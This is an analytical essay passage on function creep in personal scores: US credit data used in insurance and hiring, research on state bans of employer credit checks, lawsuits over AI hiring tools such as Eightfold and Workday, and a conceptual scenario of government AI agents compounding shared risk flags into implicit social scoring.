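Copied data can be worth buying even if it is only slightly useful. If a score saves an insurer an average of two dollars per customer, it is worth buying for one dollar per customer, even if it reveals almost nothing about any particular customer. Most records of conduct help a little in predicting most other conduct, so their owner can profit by selling them to one industry after another.

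Governments can often get the same records without paying, because even a company that promises never to sell its customers' data has to comply with a lawful order.

### How American credit data travelled

American credit files once covered much more than debts. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill that became the Fair Credit Reporting Act, described a company whose files on 45 million people recorded drinking, marital quarrels and adultery. Much of the information came from neighbours. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), which opened a lawsuit about AI hiring software, recounts this history.

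Congress passed the Act in 1970 without banning such files. The Act's definition of a consumer report still includes information on a person's character, reputation and "mode of living". Since it also lets insurers and employers use these reports, much of the later spread was legal.

Insurers began using scores based on credit files in the 1990s. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission reported that all the major car insurers used them in some way, and that the scores predicted claims. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't allow car insurers to use them. In most other states, a careful driver who misses several loan payments can pay more for car insurance.

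Many employers also check credit. In a 2012 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, 47% of employers said they did so for at least some jobs. Landlords can get credit reports too, and TransUnion, one of the three main agencies, sells them a score that uses credit data to predict evictions.

Using credit data in hiring can trap people in unemployment and bad credit. In *Employer Credit Checks*, Corbae and Glover model a worker who loses her job and falls behind on her debts. Employers avoid her because people who repay loans also tend to be more productive, and she can't repair her credit without a wage. When Corbae and Glover fitted the model to economic data, a default led to a wage loss equivalent to 2.3% a month over ten years. A lender that refuses her a loan does less harm, because she can still earn the money to pay what she owes.

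### When states banned credit checks in hiring

Washington state restricted employers' use of credit reports in 2007, and about ten other states had done the same by 2014, usually with exceptions for jobs that involve handling money. These laws are a good test of whether a limit can hold and whom it helps.

Bans on employer credit checks helped the people lawmakers intended to help. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) studied unemployed people who had recently had trouble meeting their expenses. The bans raised their job-finding rate by about 28%, and those who found work stayed in it longer.

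*"No More Credit Score": Employer Credit Check Bans and Signal Substitution*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that employment rose after the bans in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores. But employers also began asking for more education and experience, and people with middling-to-low scores, people under 22 and Black workers were worse off overall.

Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that bans on employer credit checks reduced the job-finding rate of Black job seekers by 3 percentage points. Among Black workers who did find jobs, the share who then lost them involuntarily rose by 4 points. Many supporters of the bans had expected the opposite, because Black Americans have lower credit scores on average.

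The explanation is that employers relied instead on interviews and other screening methods, whose random errors Bartik and Nelson estimate to be around 60% larger for Black applicants than for white ones. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose ability has the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. Interview errors have a standard deviation of 1 for white applicants and 1.6 for Black applicants, while credit report errors have a standard deviation of 1 for everyone. The employer combines the evidence as well as possible and hires anyone whose estimated ability is at least one standard deviation above average.

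| | Hired with interview and credit report | Hired with interview alone |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Black applicants | 9.5% | 3.0% |

When the evidence about an applicant is poor, a sensible employer assumes that the applicant is close to average, so fewer applicants meet the hiring standard. Removing the credit report has this effect on both groups, but it hurts Black applicants more because employers learn less about them from the remaining interview. In the ban-the-box experiment, employers seem to have used race to guess who had a criminal record. Removing credit reports can cause harm without a prejudiced guess by the employer, although prejudice may be one reason that interviews are less accurate for Black applicants.

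This finding seriously undermines the view that keeping data within one area of life always protects disadvantaged people. But the same bans helped people in financial trouble and may have let some of them escape Corbae and Glover's trap, so the finding doesn't show that employers should go back to reading credit reports. A state could keep the ban and encourage employers to use better job-related evidence, such as work samples. It would then have to check that this evidence was as accurate for Black applicants as for white applicants.

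The results do support defenders on one point. If employers had ignored the bans, hiring would not have changed for anyone.

### AI scores for job applicants

Employers can now buy scores that draw on much more than credit. On 20 January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed a proposed class action in California against Eightfold AI, whose software rates applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". Eightfold advertises a model that incorporates the profiles of more than a billion people, and its customers include Microsoft and PayPal.

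Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold collects information applicants never submitted, including social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and that employers often discard low-scoring applications before anyone reads them. If so, information that people gave for another purpose affects whether they get work. Eightfold denies the allegations and, according to the National Law Review, says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers".

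The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, and that the Act therefore required it to give applicants certain notices and a chance to dispute mistakes. They don't have to prove that the scores are biased or wrong. They also rely on a similar California law and on the state's unfair competition law. The federal Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one such violation for each of 100,000 applicants would total $10 million to $100 million.

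In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act doesn't apply to software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The case had moved to federal court by then and was still at the pleading stage on 29 April (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). Mills still treated the question as open on 1 October (*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026), and there appears to have been no ruling on it since.

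Whether a company that scores workers counts as a reporting agency depends largely on where its data came from. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance suggesting that a company could be one if it built scores with data from anywhere other than the employer receiving them. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so the court will have to interpret the Act without it.

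TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) objects that the plaintiffs are stretching a decades-old law and that legislators should settle the matter. The plaintiffs have a good answer on the law's age, because Congress defined a report by what it is used for, and one speaker in the 1970 debate already worried about people's reputations depending on "a stolid and unthinking machine". But the article is right that a court can solve only part of the problem. If the plaintiffs win, applicants will be able to see and dispute their reports. Employers could still consider their location data, because employment would remain a permitted use. Only a legislature could write a list of forbidden data like the one in Germany's new scoring law.

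### When governments join their records

In March 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to share unclassified data with one another to find waste and fraud. The next month, the tax authority agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of some taxpayers. Many immigrants without legal status had supplied those addresses to pay tax. Advocacy groups challenged the agreement in court.

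Neither measure gave anyone a score, but both are examples of function creep in the underlying data, and they make a later score easier to build. The clearest recent examples of governments rating individuals are programmes designed for that purpose, such as the French family benefits score and the credit records that officials in Chaoyang have had to consult since September 2026. There is much less evidence that democratic governments have taken over commercial scores to rate their citizens.

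An agency can also pass on a conclusion without the data behind it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how risk flags from SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system, could go to other bodies, such as employment services and the tax authority. The receiving agency typically sees only the words "high risk", so it can't tell which records led to the flag or how often such flags are wrong.

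### A ranking that nobody designed

Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin use SyRI as the starting point for a scenario in which many AI agents share such flags. Their case study is conceptual, and they present no experiment of their own. At the end of 2025 they knew of no welfare system that used such interacting agents, and they don't claim that the outcome is inevitable.

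In the scenario, each citizen has an agent that applies for benefits, and each public body has agents that check claims, pay them and look for fraud. A housing agent marks an applicant as high risk, perhaps because of her postcode. Other public bodies' agents then treat the mark as a fact about her. Because they use similar data and methods, they tend to reach the same conclusion, and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation.

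Agreement among agents can be misleading when some of them have copied the same flag. Suppose 5% of applicants overclaim, and a check flags 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. A flagged applicant then has a 24% chance of having overclaimed. If a second agent copies the flag and a third counts the two as independent evidence, the third will estimate 65%, even though the copy adds no new information about the applicant. One more copy, counted the same way, raises the estimate to 92%.

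These consequences then produce new data. The applicant faces more document requests and home visits, and the extra checks find mistakes that would go unnoticed in other people's files. She may stop applying for benefits to avoid the trouble, which the agents could interpret as a fall in need. Richer people can keep their agents away from sensitive data, but someone who depends on public programmes can't. Darius and colleagues call the result implicit social scoring, because the agents treat people according to a shared ranking that no official decided to create.

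Some of these steps are more plausible than others. Agencies have already passed risk flags to one another, and treating copies as independent evidence is a familiar mistake. The idea that the agents would develop lasting norms about whom to distrust is more speculative, because it comes from research on artificial societies. Agencies could also interrupt the process by attaching a source, an error rate and an expiry date to every flag. The source would show that the third agent had one piece of evidence and not two.

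But limits on individual scores might not be enough. Each agent in the scenario could keep to its own task while the flag moved between them. A regulator looking for a general score would find only separate fraud checks, so it would need to examine what information the agencies share.

### How each barrier fails

Lawmakers and operators have several ways to keep a score within its original area:

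| Barrier | How it fails | Example | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose rule | Lawmakers make the list of purposes too wide, or add to it | US law has covered credit reports for employment since 1970 | Anyone who reads the law |
| Separate databases | Someone joins them, or passes on a conclusion without the data | SyRI's risk flags | The agencies involved |
| Deletion date | Copies survive | SCHUFA's separate store of old records | An auditor or a whistleblower |
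| Ban on sale | The owner uses the data in its own other businesses, or sells a service based on it | A marketplace that also lends to its sellers | The owner and its clients |
| Right to leave | There is nowhere comparable to go, or leaving looks suspicious | American credit files | The person who tries to leave |

The public can usually see when a purpose rule fails. Voters and campaigners can oppose a bill that opens tax records to the police, for example, and try to repeal it if it passes. It is much harder to see when an agency keeps data past its deletion date, so a deletion rule needs inspectors who can search the agency's systems.

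The barriers also differ in whether anyone can repair them. A legislature can restore a rule limiting what a score may be used for, but once a hundred companies have copied a file, it can't undo the copying. Keeping databases separate makes such copying slower and easier to notice.

A new government with a majority could repeal all the legal barriers at once, so having several of them gives less protection than it seems to. But a later government can't order an agency to hand over records that it has really destroyed or that nobody ever collected.

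Limits on a score don't always loosen with time. Rongcheng narrowed its score in 2021, and American employers changed how they hired after the bans on credit checks. In both cases, however, a government had to act against an established practice.

### When leaving is a real choice

The right to leave seems to need the least enforcement, because people can use it themselves. It protects them when they can get the same thing elsewhere on similar terms. An eBay seller can move to another site, but if eBay had 90% of the buyers, a seller who left would lose most of their business.

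A single supplier of hiring software can affect people who never chose to deal with it. Workday, which sells screening tools to employers, faces a discrimination lawsuit in California. The company says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), and more than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. Job seekers who apply elsewhere may meet the same software, and they often can't tell whether it scored them.

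Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same score, it is one in five. Without a shared score, one employer's mistake matters little because she can try the next.

Workday's account suggests that its customers fall somewhere in between. It told the court in November 2026 that two companies had built the three tools in dispute, that the tools used different training data, and that each employer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. A large market share therefore doesn't prove that one score follows an applicant everywhere. Finding out would require comparing the results that the same people received from different employers.

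Letting people take their ratings to a rival company would make them less dependent on the first one, but it would also help the ratings spread to other uses. A bank or a landlord might ask to see a ride-hailing driver's record, for example, and the driver would find it hard to refuse. A law could prevent this by giving drivers the right to transfer their record to another ride-hailing company and forbidding anyone outside that business to ask for it. Where no rival exists, the right to transfer a record does little for drivers, and the operator needs the same duties as a public authority to explain and correct its scores.
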